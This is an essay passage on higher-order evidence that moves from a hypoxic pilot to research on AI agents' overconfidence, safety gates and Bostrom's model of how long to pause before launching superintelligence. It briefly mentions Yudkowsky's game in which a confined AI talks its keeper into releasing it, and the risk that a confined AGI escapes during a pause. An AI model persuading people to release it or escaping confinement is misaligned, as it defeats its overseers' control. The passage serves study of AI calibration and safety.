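Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson have defended the opposing view that a pilot who reasoned well may keep her original confidence. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2014) doubts that there is a good account of how evidence of bad reasoning could cancel reasoning that was actually good. Suppose one rule tells the pilot to believe what her figures support, and a second tells her to lower her confidence when she may have misapplied the first. She may have misapplied the second rule too, so she seems to need a third. If the series has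 to stop somewhere, defenders of the track record need to explain why it should not stop at the first rule. Those who let the pilot keep her confidence can still criticise her for ignoring the altimeter, since the same habit will kill her on a day when she has calculated badly.

On this view, the pilot would think that she almost certainly has enough fuel, but also that her evidence may well not support that belief. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, say that taking both kinds of evidence at face value leads to this kind of seemingly irrational incoherence.

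A more practical objection is that the pilot can't use the advice. Imagine 100 pilots in her state who all conclude that they have enough fuel, 50 of them wrongly, and suppose that running out is 10 times as bad as diverting:

| What the pilots do | Total loss, in diversions |
|---|---|
| All divert | 100 |
| All fly on | 500 |
| Those who reasoned well fly on, and the rest divert | 50 |

The last row has the lowest loss, and the original evidence supports it for each pilot. But the 50 who made mistakes also believe they reasoned well, so if every pilot tries to follow the advice, the result is the middle row. This is close to BonJour's complaint about Norman, whose reliability is no use to him while he can't detect it.

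The track record therefore seems the better guide to action, because a policy has to work for people who can't tell which group they are in. Smithies, in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, ties belief more closely to action, holding that if a pilot should not act on the assumption that she has enough fuel, she should not believe it either. Someone who rejects that link can say that the pilot should divert even though her calculation was sound, as an instructor reviewing the flight might want to.

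An outside check makes the choice between the two views less important, because it is worth almost the same under both. Suppose a controller on the ground can redo the calculation without error. Count a diversion as a loss of 1 and, as before, running out of fuel as 10 times as bad. Without the controller's answer, a pilot who is still 95 per cent confident that she has enough fuel flies on, at an expected loss of 0.5. With it, she diverts only in the 5 per cent of cases where fuel is short, so her expected loss falls to 0.05 and the answer is worth 0.45. A pilot whose confidence has dropped to 50 per cent diverts without the answer, at a loss of 1. With it, she diverts half the time, so her expected loss falls to 0.5 and the answer is worth 0.5.

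### What aviation does about hypoxia

The figure of one half is much too pessimistic for most real flights. Healthy people usually have few problems below about 12,000 feet apart from poorer night vision. The effects at lower altitudes are subtle, and pilots may not notice them. In one set of simulator flights at 10,000 feet, pilots short of oxygen held their altitude and heading well but made more procedural errors than a comparison group. Their ratings of their own symptoms gave only limited signs of a problem. Gilbey, Mundel and colleagues (2010), in *A pilot test of the effect of mild-hypoxia on unrealistically optimistic risk*, found some evidence that people judge risks more optimistically even at a simulated 8,000 feet, but the finding is tentative and they called for a larger study.

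The danger is much greater at higher altitudes. AVweb's *Every Breath You Take*, an article that Elga cites, describes a near-fatal accident in which hypoxia at 21,000 feet impaired a pilot's judgement and led to mistakes in managing the fuel. Slow failures seem the most dangerous. On the website Code7700, a professional pilot lists at least five aircraft lost because they failed to pressurise properly, and knows of none lost through sudden decompression, which a crew can hardly miss.

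One response is to train pilots in an altitude chamber, where instructors lower the air pressure while the pilots do simple tasks, so that each can learn their own early symptoms. The instructors have enough oxygen and can see mistakes that the trainees miss, so the record of those mistakes does not depend on the judgement being tested. Pilots also learn to watch one another. A writer for AOPA, an American association of private pilots, recalled that a colleague's hands began to shake in the chamber, which in an ordinary cockpit could have warned everyone else.

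Another response is to fix the decision in advance. American rules require the crew of a private aircraft to use oxygen after 30 minutes at cabin altitudes between 12,500 and 14,000 feet, and at all times above 14,000 feet. The pilot can follow this rule by reading an altimeter and a clock, without judging how well she is thinking. Pilots also learn to respond to suspected hypoxia by putting on a mask and descending before they look for the cause. Elga assumes for simplicity that hypoxia does not affect how the pilot reasons about the warning. A drill learned on the ground is useful because that assumption may be false and because, according to AVweb, at very high altitudes she may have only seconds to act sensibly.

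Pilots also carry instruments. The American magazine Flying recommends a fingertip oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen, because people short of oxygen often feel euphoric. The oximeter is also useful after the flight. Connolly (2021) explains in *Hypoxia-Like Events in Aircraft* that symptoms in the air are often mild and brief and leave no trace, so investigators have to rely heavily on the pilot's own account. A track record built from such accounts has some of the weakness of Roxanne's.

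### When free information does harm

An instrument helps only if the agent reads it correctly. In 2005 the crew of Helios Airways flight 522 took off with a pressurisation switch in the wrong position. A horn sounded as the cabin air thinned, but the crew mistook it for a warning about take-off settings, which used the same horn. They lost consciousness, the aircraft flew on until its fuel ran out, and everyone on board died.

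Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, assumes an agent that is certain to draw the right conclusion from it. To see what happens otherwise, take the example from the start again, with a 10 per cent probability of a fault, a test that is right nine times in ten, and a loss of 10 from holding off. Let an error cost 500, and let the test be free. Now suppose that the agent misreads three results in ten, taking a pass for an alarm or an alarm for a pass. It then receives the right answer only 66 per cent of the time:

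$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66.$$

| Agent | What it does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Has no test | Holds off | 10 |
| Reads every result correctly | Acts on a pass | 6.8 |
| Misreads three in ten and does not know it | Acts on what it takes for a pass | 20.7 |
| Misreads three in ten and allows for it | Holds off whatever it reads | 10 |

The agent that does not know about its misreadings expects to lose 6.8, so the theorem still holds by its own estimate. It actually loses 20.7, twice what it would have lost without looking. The agent that allows for its misreadings loses nothing by looking, because it takes into account how much they weaken the test.

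Anna Salamon (2010), in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, compares unreliable reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. His advice can hurt people who don't know his limits, but those who do can listen and discount it. She concedes in a footnote that, according to some studies, people can't discount advice this way, though she thinks keeping track of when the friend has been right should help. Someone who knows they will be unable to discount a result is like the third agent, except that they can foresee the 20.7. They would do better to refuse the free test or have someone else read it.

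### Too little confidence

An agent that takes all this seriously may come to doubt everything it does. In *The Sin of Underconfidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) warns that people who learn about bias may overcorrect, because they know they are biased but not by how much. While practising for a maths test as a child, he found that his scores were getting worse, so he looked at his answer sheets and saw he had been erasing correct answers. When he decided to trust his instincts, his scores rose.

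Yudkowsky calls underconfidence a "stopping mistake", meaning that it prevents the experience that would correct it. An overconfident agent sees the failures it survives, but an agent that never uses an ability gets no new evidence about it, so its low opinion of itself can last indefinitely.

His remedy is to test the ability instead of arguing about it. He once wondered whether he could win a game in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it, so he played it and won. When large sums were at stake, he won only one game in three, and he took that as the limit of his ability at the time.

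The test can be worthwhile even for an agent that expects to fail it. Suppose the agent will have 100 chances to use a capability and loses 10 each time it holds off. If it uses the capability, it loses an average of 2 each time if the capability is good and 60 if it is bad. An agent that sees a 20 per cent chance of the capability being good will hold off every time and lose 1,000. With a good capability, it could lose only 200. A harmless trial that showed whether the capability was good would therefore have a 20 per cent chance of saving 800, which makes it worth 160. If running the trial lost the agent 20, it would still be worthwhile unless the agent was more than 97.5 per cent sure that the capability was bad.

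An agent also needs a specific reason to doubt its own reasoning. Elga imagines a scholar who tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford, goes to Oxford, and comes to accept a philosophical distinction he would have rejected at Harvard. If Oxford made him accept its famous professors' arguments more readily than his own standards allow, he should become less confident. But Oxford may instead have given him different standards, which he applies perfectly. Elga argues that the coin toss then gives him no new reason for doubt, beyond the general worry that anybody's standards might be wrong. The pilot's altimeter reading is evidence of a particular malfunction in her reasoning. The general possibility that she might be mistaken was already there on the ground, and if it were a reason to divert, it would also be a reason never to take off.

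Yudkowsky recommends challenges that might humiliate a person over ones that could kill them. Norman can check his hunches against a newspaper at no risk to anyone, so BonJour's argument gives him a reason to do that before he gives up on them. Flying on to Hawaii would be a dangerous way for the pilot to find out whether she is thinking clearly. She can instead test how well she calculates at 15,000 feet in an altitude chamber, where an instructor marks her answers and can turn the oxygen back on.

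## AI agents that judge their own ability before acting

Researchers can test how well a language model judges its own ability by asking how likely it is to succeed at a task, letting it try, and comparing the prediction with the result. Because software marks the answers, they can do this on hundreds of tasks, whereas an instructor in an altitude chamber can check only a few pilots' answers to a few sums at a time. The results matter most for *AI agents*, programs in which a language model edits files, runs commands or sends messages by itself and can do damage before anyone checks its work.

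### Predicting success on a single task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. In their first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems, after a warning that failing later would be a very serious mistake. It then attempted the problems separately. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering, so that no model could solve a problem before estimating its chance of success.

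Every model overestimated how many problems it would solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

A model can overestimate its chance of success and still give higher estimates to the problems it is more likely to solve. Its *discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen problem it solved got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen problem it failed. Random guessing scores 0.5, and most models scored higher. Good discrimination makes overconfidence easier to correct. If a model's estimates are always 30 points too high, a user can subtract 30 from each. The same subtraction could fix the average for a model that gives every problem the same estimate, but it wouldn't help the user choose which problems to give the model.

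### Contracts that can lose money

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A model that accepted a contract earned \$1 for correct code and lost \$1 for faulty code, and declining earned nothing. Half of the contracts were within the model's ability and half were beyond it, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, the same as declining all of them. A model that accepted only the contracts within its ability would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers told the model the result of each attempt and instructed it to treat a failure as a sign of overconfidence.

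Only some models learned from this. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned close to nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of what it was offered, as a model with perfect knowledge of its limits would, and its profits rose.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, while Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet. But every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50 per cent, even though half of the contracts were too hard for it.

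The gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since the models got hardly any better at telling which ones they could fulfil. Suppose a model accepts 98 per cent of the contracts it can fulfil and 90 per cent of those it can't, which earns 4 cents a contract. If it demands more confidence before accepting, but is no better at telling the two kinds apart, it might accept 65 per cent and 35 per cent respectively, which earns 15 cents.

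Barkan and colleagues also checked whether each model's decisions fitted its estimates. They looked for a cut-off estimate above which the model accepted a contract and below which it declined, and these cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. The models therefore resembled the overconfident agent in the five-number example, which chose sensibly given a wrong prior.

The models were also risk-averse, judging by their cut-offs. An agent that maximises average profit accepts any contract with more than a 50 per cent chance of success. One that requires a 70 per cent chance gives a dollar lost 2.3 times the weight of a dollar gained. Risk aversion can hide overconfidence, because a model that adds 20 points to every estimate but requires 70 per cent makes the same choices as a calibrated model that requires 50. The two errors cancel only by luck and may not cancel when the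 stakes change.

### Estimates during and after the work

The researchers expected a model's estimates of its chance of success to become more accurate as it worked on a task. In their third experiment, they gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in software projects. Each model could take up to 70 actions per task and made a new estimate after every action.

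All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Their confidence then crept up on the tasks they went on to fail, until their discrimination was worse than at the start. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. (If a benchmark's tests wrongly reject some correct code, a model will look more overconfident than it is. That might explain part of the gap, but not why the gap grew during a task.)

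Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from a harder collection, SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes about 107 lines of code on average. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that the first would succeed. The second agent made its estimates in several ways:

- Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it.
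- During the attempt, it read the record of what the first agent had done so far.
- After the attempt, it read the finished change and judged whether it was correct.
- In a variation on the last of these, its instructions told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The average estimates were nearly all too high:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
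| Estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

An error of this size can reverse an agent's decision about whether to submit its work. With a 77 per cent chance of success, the agent should submit if a failure does less than 3.3 times as much harm as a success does good, but with a 22 per cent chance that limit falls to about 0.3 times.

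The estimates fell during the attempt by almost the same amount whether it was going to succeed or fail, so the decline is weak evidence of growing self-knowledge. For Claude Opus 4.5, they ended below the true success rate. Barkan and colleagues had found that confidence rose during the work. They questioned the agent doing the task, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an observer. This may explain the difference, although the models and tasks also differed.

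Seeing the finished work did not help the second agent tell successes from failures. For all three models, discrimination was slightly better before the attempt than after it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, it was 0.62 before and 0.58 after. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution makes the second agent more confident. In one task, the first agent had to add a display setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the second agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success, because the first would have to know the setting's exact internal name. After reading a tidy-looking solution, it raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the solution failed.

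### What looking for bugs adds

Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their average estimate of the chance that a change was correct by 12 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review. It sometimes uncovered a real fault. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85 per cent chance of being correct to a one-line change that failed. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would discard the new information, and gave the change a 25 per cent chance.

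The bug search lowered estimates but did not always make them more informative. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so subtracting a fixed amount from its ordinary estimates would have worked about as well. Statistically rescaling the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration than the bug search. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini), but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The search also raised the cost per task from \$0.23 to \$0.52.

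The models tended to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of asking several of them. Before the attempt, all three agreed in 87 per cent of cases on whether it would probably succeed, but they were right in only 13 per cent of those cases. With the bug search, they agreed in only 44 per cent of cases, but were right in 38 per cent of those.

Barkan and colleagues' paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, while Kaddour and colleagues' is a preprint. Neither paper tested models released in 2026, so the newest models may be better or worse calibrated than the ones they tested.

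### Training a model to hand over

An overconfident model might learn its limits from training. In the preprint *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide whether to answer a question or pass it to a stronger model. They used Qwen3 and OLMo2 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

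First, each model attempted every training question five times. The researchers labelled a maths question as within the model's ability if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. The labels came from an answer key, which avoids the circularity of Roxanne checking her fuel gauge against itself. The model then learned to predict the label from the question alone.

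Training can change the ability that the model is learning to predict. When Yang and colleagues trained models to reproduce the labels, the models kept on average only 34 per cent of their original performance in maths and 20 per cent in science, so the labels no longer described what the models could do. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct decision and penalised each wrong one, kept all their original performance on average. Most of them also judged their limits better than with the other training methods.

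The researchers scored how well a model judged its limits, giving equal weight to recognising questions it could answer and questions it couldn't. A perfect score is 1. Reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 0.51 to 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science.

The trained model's predictions of its own failures were also useful in practice. By itself, the model answered 69 per cent of a set of maths questions correctly, and a much larger model answered 86 per cent correctly. When the small model handed the larger one the questions it predicted it would get wrong, the pair answered 80 per cent correctly. Handing over the same number of questions at random gave 72 per cent.

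The models seem to have learned something about their own ability, not just which questions are hard for everyone. Yang and colleagues compared the models' decisions on 722 programming problems with each model's own success rate and with that of an unrelated model. The decisions tracked a model's own success rate even after the researchers allowed for the unrelated model's. They tracked the unrelated model's rate only weakly once the researchers allowed for the model's own.

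This training would not be enough for an agent that can do serious harm. A model that gets a maths question right one time in five has about a 67 per cent chance of at least one right answer in five attempts, so it will often learn to attempt questions that it usually gets wrong. The reward also treated needless handovers and failed attempts as equally bad, so it did not teach the agent to hand over more readily when an error would do more harm. Yang and colleagues also tried a reward that accounts for accuracy and the cost of handing over, which is closer to what is needed when errors can do serious harm.

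### When each check shrinks the reward

Instead of handing over a task, an agent can check something before acting. In the preprint *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied agents that lose part of their reward with each check. An agent earns $\gamma^t$ if it succeeds after $t$ checks, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and nothing if it fails. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, the first check reduces the reward by 0.2 and the second by another 0.16, but in the five-number example the penalty for testing was fixed.

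Their simplest task is a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess, or look inside a box first. Suppose that the probabilities for three boxes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Guessing the first box is worth 0.6. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, the agent does better by looking in the first box and, if it is empty, in the second:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.8^2 = 0.736.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.5, looking first is worth at most 0.45, so the agent should guess. More generally, looking is never worth more than $\gamma$, because the prize is worth only $\gamma$ by the time the agent finds it. The agent should therefore guess whenever its best box has a probability above $\gamma$.

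Below that point, Ding and colleagues' rule is to look in the most likely box. The rule is right for two boxes but not always for three. For example, if three boxes are equally likely and $\gamma$ is 0.4, guessing is worth 0.33 and following the rule only about 0.27.

The researchers gave the game to Qwen3-8B, a small model. It followed their strategy in 94 of 100 games when its instructions included the probabilities and it could reason before acting. When it couldn't reason first, it did so in only 20. Without the probabilities, it followed the strategy in 23, which is less surprising because the strategy depends on them.

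Probabilities are not given in real tasks, so Ding and colleagues' method, Calibrate-Then-Act, estimates them first and includes them in the model's instructions. The researchers tested it on factual questions where the model could look up a passage before answering. The model answered 23 per cent correctly from memory and 58 per cent after a lookup. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. The researchers rescaled that confidence using the model's record on other questions, which cut the difference to 3 points.

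| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always look up a passage | 0.213 |
| Never look up a passage | 0.226 |
| The model decides | 0.283 |
| The model decides, knowing its calibrated chance of success | 0.293 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model decide, and the calibrated probabilities added a little more. The probabilities changed behaviour more clearly in another task, where the agent had to open a data file whose format it could partly guess from the file's name. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always tested the format before running its code, whatever the relative penalties for testing and running. An agent that also received estimated probabilities learned to skip the test when the penalty for running the code was low, and its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent without them.

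The lowest possible reward in all these tasks is zero, so an attempt can never turn out worse than giving up, and the agent has no reason to hold off. The method would need another option for tasks where a failed attempt can do harm, such as deleting files or sending money.

### A gate that checks selectively

Wang and colleagues included that option in AMV-Guard, their software gate for agents that act on remembered facts. When the agent proposes an action, the gate lists the facts the action depends on. Sending a text message, for example, requires the right phone number and a working mobile connection. The gate estimates the probability that each stored fact is wrong and weighs this against the harm an error would do. It then works out which available check, if any, is worth doing. It recalculates after each result until it allows the action or holds off. If a check shows that a fact is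 wrong, the agent can propose a different action.

They tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools for tasks like sending messages and changing phone settings. Two thirds of the proposed actions would have done harm, usually because something had changed since the agent stored a fact. The table leaves out cases in which the agent misunderstood the task from the start:

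| Policy | Cases with a harmful action | Average cost of checks | Cases in which the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Always check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Choose checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

The always-check policy used the most resources and still let through more than a third of the harmful actions. Wang and colleagues do not break the harm down by cause, but the rules of the experiment suggest an explanation. Some checks were right only 90 or 70 per cent of the time, and some contradicted each other. An agent following the policy ran whatever checks its budget allowed, then acted unless some fact remained unchecked or unknown, without assessing whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

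If an action has a two-in-three chance of being harmful and passes a check that is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance of harm is still 46 per cent. If the check is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 18 per cent. AMV-Guard does not allow an action whose chance of serious harm is above 5 per cent, so it would hold off in both cases unless a better check was available.

This is also why the safer policy, AMV-Guard, acted less often. It allowed every safe action, but only a third of the original actions were safe. In about 11 per cent of cases, the agent acted on a revised plan. In 32 per cent it finished without needing to act, and in the remaining 24 per cent it held off.

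The gate's advantage depended on calibrated probabilities. When Wang and colleagues gave it the uncorrected confidence figures that came with the memories and the model's own estimates, it never triggered a check. It allowed 99 per cent of the actions, and 66 per cent of cases ended in harm, almost as many as with no gate. Correcting the figures with a tenth of the training data cut the harm rate to 3.4 per cent, and using all the data cut it to zero.

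The gate also needed to evaluate more than one check ahead. In a trial on separate data, a version that valued checks one at a time allowed only 17 per cent of safe actions, because it missed pairs of checks that were worth running together. A version that considered two checks at a time allowed every safe action.

### How far the zero goes

The agent may still have done harm where this table shows a zero, because the table leaves out cases where it had misunderstood the task. For example, a gate that tests whether a phone number is current would not detect that the user wanted to message someone else. When those cases are included, 7 per cent of all cases ended in harm with AMV-Guard, compared with 28 per cent when the agent always checked.

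Measured task success was between 68 and 75 per cent for all four policies, so a developer who looked only at finished tasks would have seen little reason to install the gate. Task success was a poor indicator of the harm, as the count of extra heartbeats had been.

Results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where Wang and colleagues used only the core of the decision rule. Harm occurred in 19 per cent of cases when the agent always acted, 6.3 per cent when it always checked, and 7.9 per cent with the gate. The gate led to slightly more harm than always checking, but it allowed 71 per cent of the safe actions instead of 55 per cent. With only 200 trials, the differences between the gate and the other checking policies are uncertain.

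Wang and colleagues also tested the gate with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. It again prevented all the harm from outdated facts in ToolSandbox, and its checks cost 59 per cent less than checks chosen in advance. However, the agent completed 70 per cent of its tasks instead of 75 per cent.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

AMV-Guard learns its probabilities from past simulated cases, where mistakes did no lasting damage because the simulation could be restarted. An agent in the real world may have to learn from actions it can't undo. Most theories of learning assume that an agent can recover from any error, so it can try everything and make up its losses later.

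*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two possible actions. One leads to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low ones, and the agent has no information about which is which. It can't safely try either action, but if it avoids one, it may miss the high rewards. No learning method can guarantee a good result in this situation without some further assumption.

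Their assumption is that the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the present situation. The agent acts on its own in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. Its *regret* is the total reward that the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus what the agent earned. Plaut and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, two things happen:

- The agent's average regret per step shrinks towards zero, so it does almost as well as the mentor.
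- The share of steps on which it asks for help also shrinks towards zero.

The first result limits permanent disasters as well as small errors. If an early mistake ruined everything that followed, regret would grow in proportion to the length of the period. For average regret to approach zero, the probability of making such a mistake when the mentor would have avoided it must also approach zero, though it need not be zero over any particular period.

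The proof requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones. The agent can then judge how familiar a situation is instead of how able it is, which may be easier. But an unfamiliar situation can seem familiar, as it did to the crew of the Helios flight when they heard the warning horn. If an agent's similarity measure rated such a situation as familiar, the agent would not ask for help.

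The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. If one number is enough to describe a situation, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps. If ten numbers are needed, it takes about four million times as many. Agents may learn faster in practice, since the bound covers the worst case. The mentor must also be available at every step, and the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, who may be fallible.

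Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut removed the mentor in a preprint, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). In each new situation, their agent either follows an existing policy or abstains for a reward of zero. Following the policy has limited possible gains but unlimited possible losses. The agent abstains outside a trusted region of situations. Within that region, it follows the policy unless earlier results show that doing so would cause harm. Under their assumptions, the agent's average regret compared with the best possible choices also approaches zero.

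An agent can judge some situations without acting in them if rewards change only gradually from one situation to the next. Suppose the reward can change by at most 1 per unit of distance between situations, and the agent has just lost 5. It then knows that acting anywhere less than 5 units away would also do harm, so it can abstain there without trying. However, it had to take the first loss to learn this. Keeping the agent to a limited region limits the size of such losses but does not prevent them.

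Liaw and Plaut also assume that each situation arises independently of what the agent did before, so a bad action does immediate harm but does not make later situations worse. This assumption excludes "Heaven or Hell", which the mentor's guarantee covers. Abstaining must also be safe. An agent that answers questions can usually stay silent without harm, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't safely abstain by ceasing to steer.

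## When to launch superintelligence: models of a pause before use

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that humanity can't safely abstain from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Abstaining would avoid the risk of being killed by such an AI, but about 170,000 people would still die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that it might remove. Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery for a patient who may die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation. Waiting for a better surgeon improves the odds that the operation succeeds, but the patient may die before it takes place.

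Bostrom's working paper counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, for later work. He adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version has two options, launching at once and never launching. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If $x$ is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

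$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which means when $x$ is below about 97 per cent.

That figure is less robust than it looks. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. If people care 3 per cent less about each year than about the one before, most of the 1,400 years count for very little, and the limit falls to 44 per cent. (Bostrom also considers that life might get better as well as longer, which raises it again.)

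The 97 per cent limit applies only to someone who must either launch now or never launch. Someone who can wait until the risk is lower should usually refuse a launch that is 90 per cent likely to kill everyone, even though launching would be better than giving up the technology for good.

### When to stop waiting

Let $m$ be the yearly chance that a person dies of something else before the launch. Let $p$ be the present risk that a launch would kill everyone, and let $k$ be the rate at which safety research lowers that risk. ($k$ is a continuous rate, so a $k$ of 0.5 means that the risk falls by 39 per cent in a year.) The years people live before the launch are few compared with 1,400, so a simplified version can ignore them. All that matters then is the chance of being alive after a successful launch. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and the launch comes after $t$ years, that chance is

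$$e^{-mt}\left(1-p_0e^{-kt}\right).$$

The first factor is the chance of living until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it.

Waiting a little longer reduces the risk from the launch at a rate of $kp$. It also gives people time to die of something else, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so that loss builds up at a rate of $m(1-p)$. Waiting is worthwhile as long as $kp$ is larger than $m(1-p)$. The agent should therefore launch when the risk has fallen to

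$$p = \frac{m}{m+k}.$$

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an $m$ of 0.025. If $k$ is 0.5, the agent should launch when the risk falls to 4.8 per cent. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, waiting gains 10 percentage points of safety a year and loses 2 to other deaths, so the agent should wait about 2.9 years for the risk to fall that far. If $k$ is only 0.05, the agent should launch at any risk below 33 per cent, so with the same starting risk it should launch at once.

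| Rate at which the risk falls, $k$ | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | none | 8.1 years |
| 0.1 | 20% | none | 9.2 years |
| 0.3 | 7.7% | 3.2 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 2.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are in the middle of the table, where safety research moves at a moderate speed. When research is slow, another year of waiting brings the same number of deaths but hardly any extra safety, so the agent should accept a high risk. When research is fast, the agent should wait until the risk is low, which does not take long.

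Bostrom's own formula includes the years before the launch and the deaths that continue after it. The launch risk is then $(m-m_1)/(m+k)$, where $m_1$ is the death rate after a successful launch. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by half each year, his formula gives a wait of 2.6 years and the simplified rule gives 2.5. (One entry in his table of waits appears to be a slip. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the table gives 14.3 years but the formula gives about 31.)

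The acceptable risk in this model never rises above $m/(m+k)$, however good life after the launch might be. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a larger benefit pushes the acceptable risk towards 100 per cent. When waiting is possible, a larger benefit also gives more reason to avoid losing it in a failed launch, and the two effects cancel.

### Why pause after the capability exists

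The models so far assume that the agent can launch at any time and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom's next model separates the years before anyone can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) from a deliberate pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause, because researchers would no longer have to study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. They could examine the actual system in confinement, and perhaps use its abilities in their research. Progress would slow again after they solved the easiest problems.

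In one of his scenarios AGI is available immediately. The last column below applies the simplified rule to each stage of the pause:

| Stage of the pause | Yearly fall in risk | Launch if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 2% |
| Next year | 25% | 8% |
| Next five years | 5% | 33% |
| After that | 2% | 55% |

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent. It falls to 14 per cent by the end of the first stage and to 10.5 per cent by the end of the second. Both figures are too high to launch while research is moving fast. Once research slows to 5 per cent a year, 10.5 per cent is well below the new limit, so the agent should launch after 1.3 years.

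Bostrom's full model also includes discounting, better lives after the launch and some risk aversion, and it gives the same pause of 1.3 years. At a starting risk of 1 per cent it is best not to pause, at 5 per cent the best pause is 3.6 months, and at 80 per cent or more it is 6.3 years. The same lengths recur because the pauses end when research slows down.

Bostrom also lets the agent bring AGI forward and then pause before launching it, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would otherwise take five years to arrive, and the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year until then. The best launch date is 5.3 years from now, when the risk would be about 8 per cent. Building AGI at once and pausing for 1.3 years allows a launch four years earlier, at a risk of 10.5 per cent. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, nearly 10 per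 cent of people would die in those four years, which is more than the added risk of launching earlier.

The motto assumes that initial burst of progress, which is a guess. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell by 5 per cent a year from the day AGI existed, it would be best not to pause at all. The motto also assumes that the early stages are safe. Bostrom points out that systems close to AGI could spread new bioweapons or provoke a war while the world waits. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best length of pause would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. The system under study might also escape, and the more likely that is, the more the pause resembles testing a gene drive in an open field.

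### Tests that can fail

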